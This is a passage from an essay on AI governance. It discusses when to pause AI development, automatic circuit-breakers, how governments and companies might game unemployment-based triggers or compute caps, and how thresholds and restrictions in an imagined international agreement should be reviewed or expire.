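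Calero accepts that a full pause may be right if harm arrives suddenly, if there are no reliable warning signs, or if preparation takes too long. The MIRI researchers who want an immediate halt believe warning signs are unreliable, so they disagree with Calero largely about how well tests can detect danger in advance. A biological threat may fit his exceptions better than job losses do, because one release could do most of the harm.

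He also suggests automatic circuit-breakers, because a central body may decide too slowly when AI is improving quickly. In the imaginary agreement, the temporary limit after a security event takes effect automatically. The economic restrictions don't need to be automatic, because the panel has had a year of readings by then.

### Gaming the numbers

Requiring two conditions gives a government two ways to avoid the trigger. If growth is 6%, the government only has to keep the rise in unemployment at 0.9 points, for example by moving some people into training schemes. A response that grows gradually makes this less tempting. Suppose the agreement imposes a 20% tax on AI use once unexplained unemployment reaches two points. A government that gets the figure down to 1.9 saves its companies the whole tax. If the tax were 10% for each unexplained point, the same reduction would lower the tax only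 from 20% to 19%.

Companies would look for loopholes in the limits. Calero warns that a firm could split in two so that each half stays under the cap, and recommends counting related firms' computing together. A firm could also record research as "inference", the ordinary running of models for customers. Inspectors can roughly check this by subtracting customer use from the firm's total capacity. The limit on single training runs also helps, because a very large run is harder to pass off as something else.

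A cap on each company also slows only the companies that reach it, so their competitors can catch up. More developers would then have dangerous models, which may make an accident more likely. Companies that are behind also stand to gain if the trigger goes off, so their governments may be slow to dispute a doubtful alarm.

### Review dates and expiry

Even thresholds set in good faith go out of date. Ball and colleagues estimate that unemployment's response to growth rose from 0.48 before 1984 to 0.62 afterwards. With the later figure, 6% growth should cut unemployment by about 2.5 points instead of two. If unemployment rose by one point instead, 3.5 points would be unexplained. The agreement could require statisticians to update such estimates every two years by a published method, using only data from before AI came into wide use. Before any new threshold took effect, they would test it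 on past decades and publish every false alarm it would have caused.

If the parties can't agree on a new threshold by the review date, the old one should stay in force. Letting thresholds expire automatically would reward any government that refused to negotiate.

Restrictions are different, and economic ones should weaken unless the panel renews them. The tax on AI use might fall by a quarter of its original rate every three months, ending after a year. This limits the harm from a false alarm and partly answers an objection Calero raises to building such powers early, which is that governments will use them even when they are not the best tool. A limit imposed after a security event should instead remain until the panel finds that the developer has fixed the problem, because lifting it too soon could allow the same attack again.

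The pair of triggers would make a poor condition for lifting the economic restrictions. If the restrictions worked, they would slow the AI boom, and growth might drop below 4% while the displaced workers were still unemployed. The pair would no longer be met, so the restrictions would end and firms could start replacing people again. The panel should therefore check whether employment in exposed jobs has recovered, and loosen the restrictions in stages so that it can tighten them if the losses resume.
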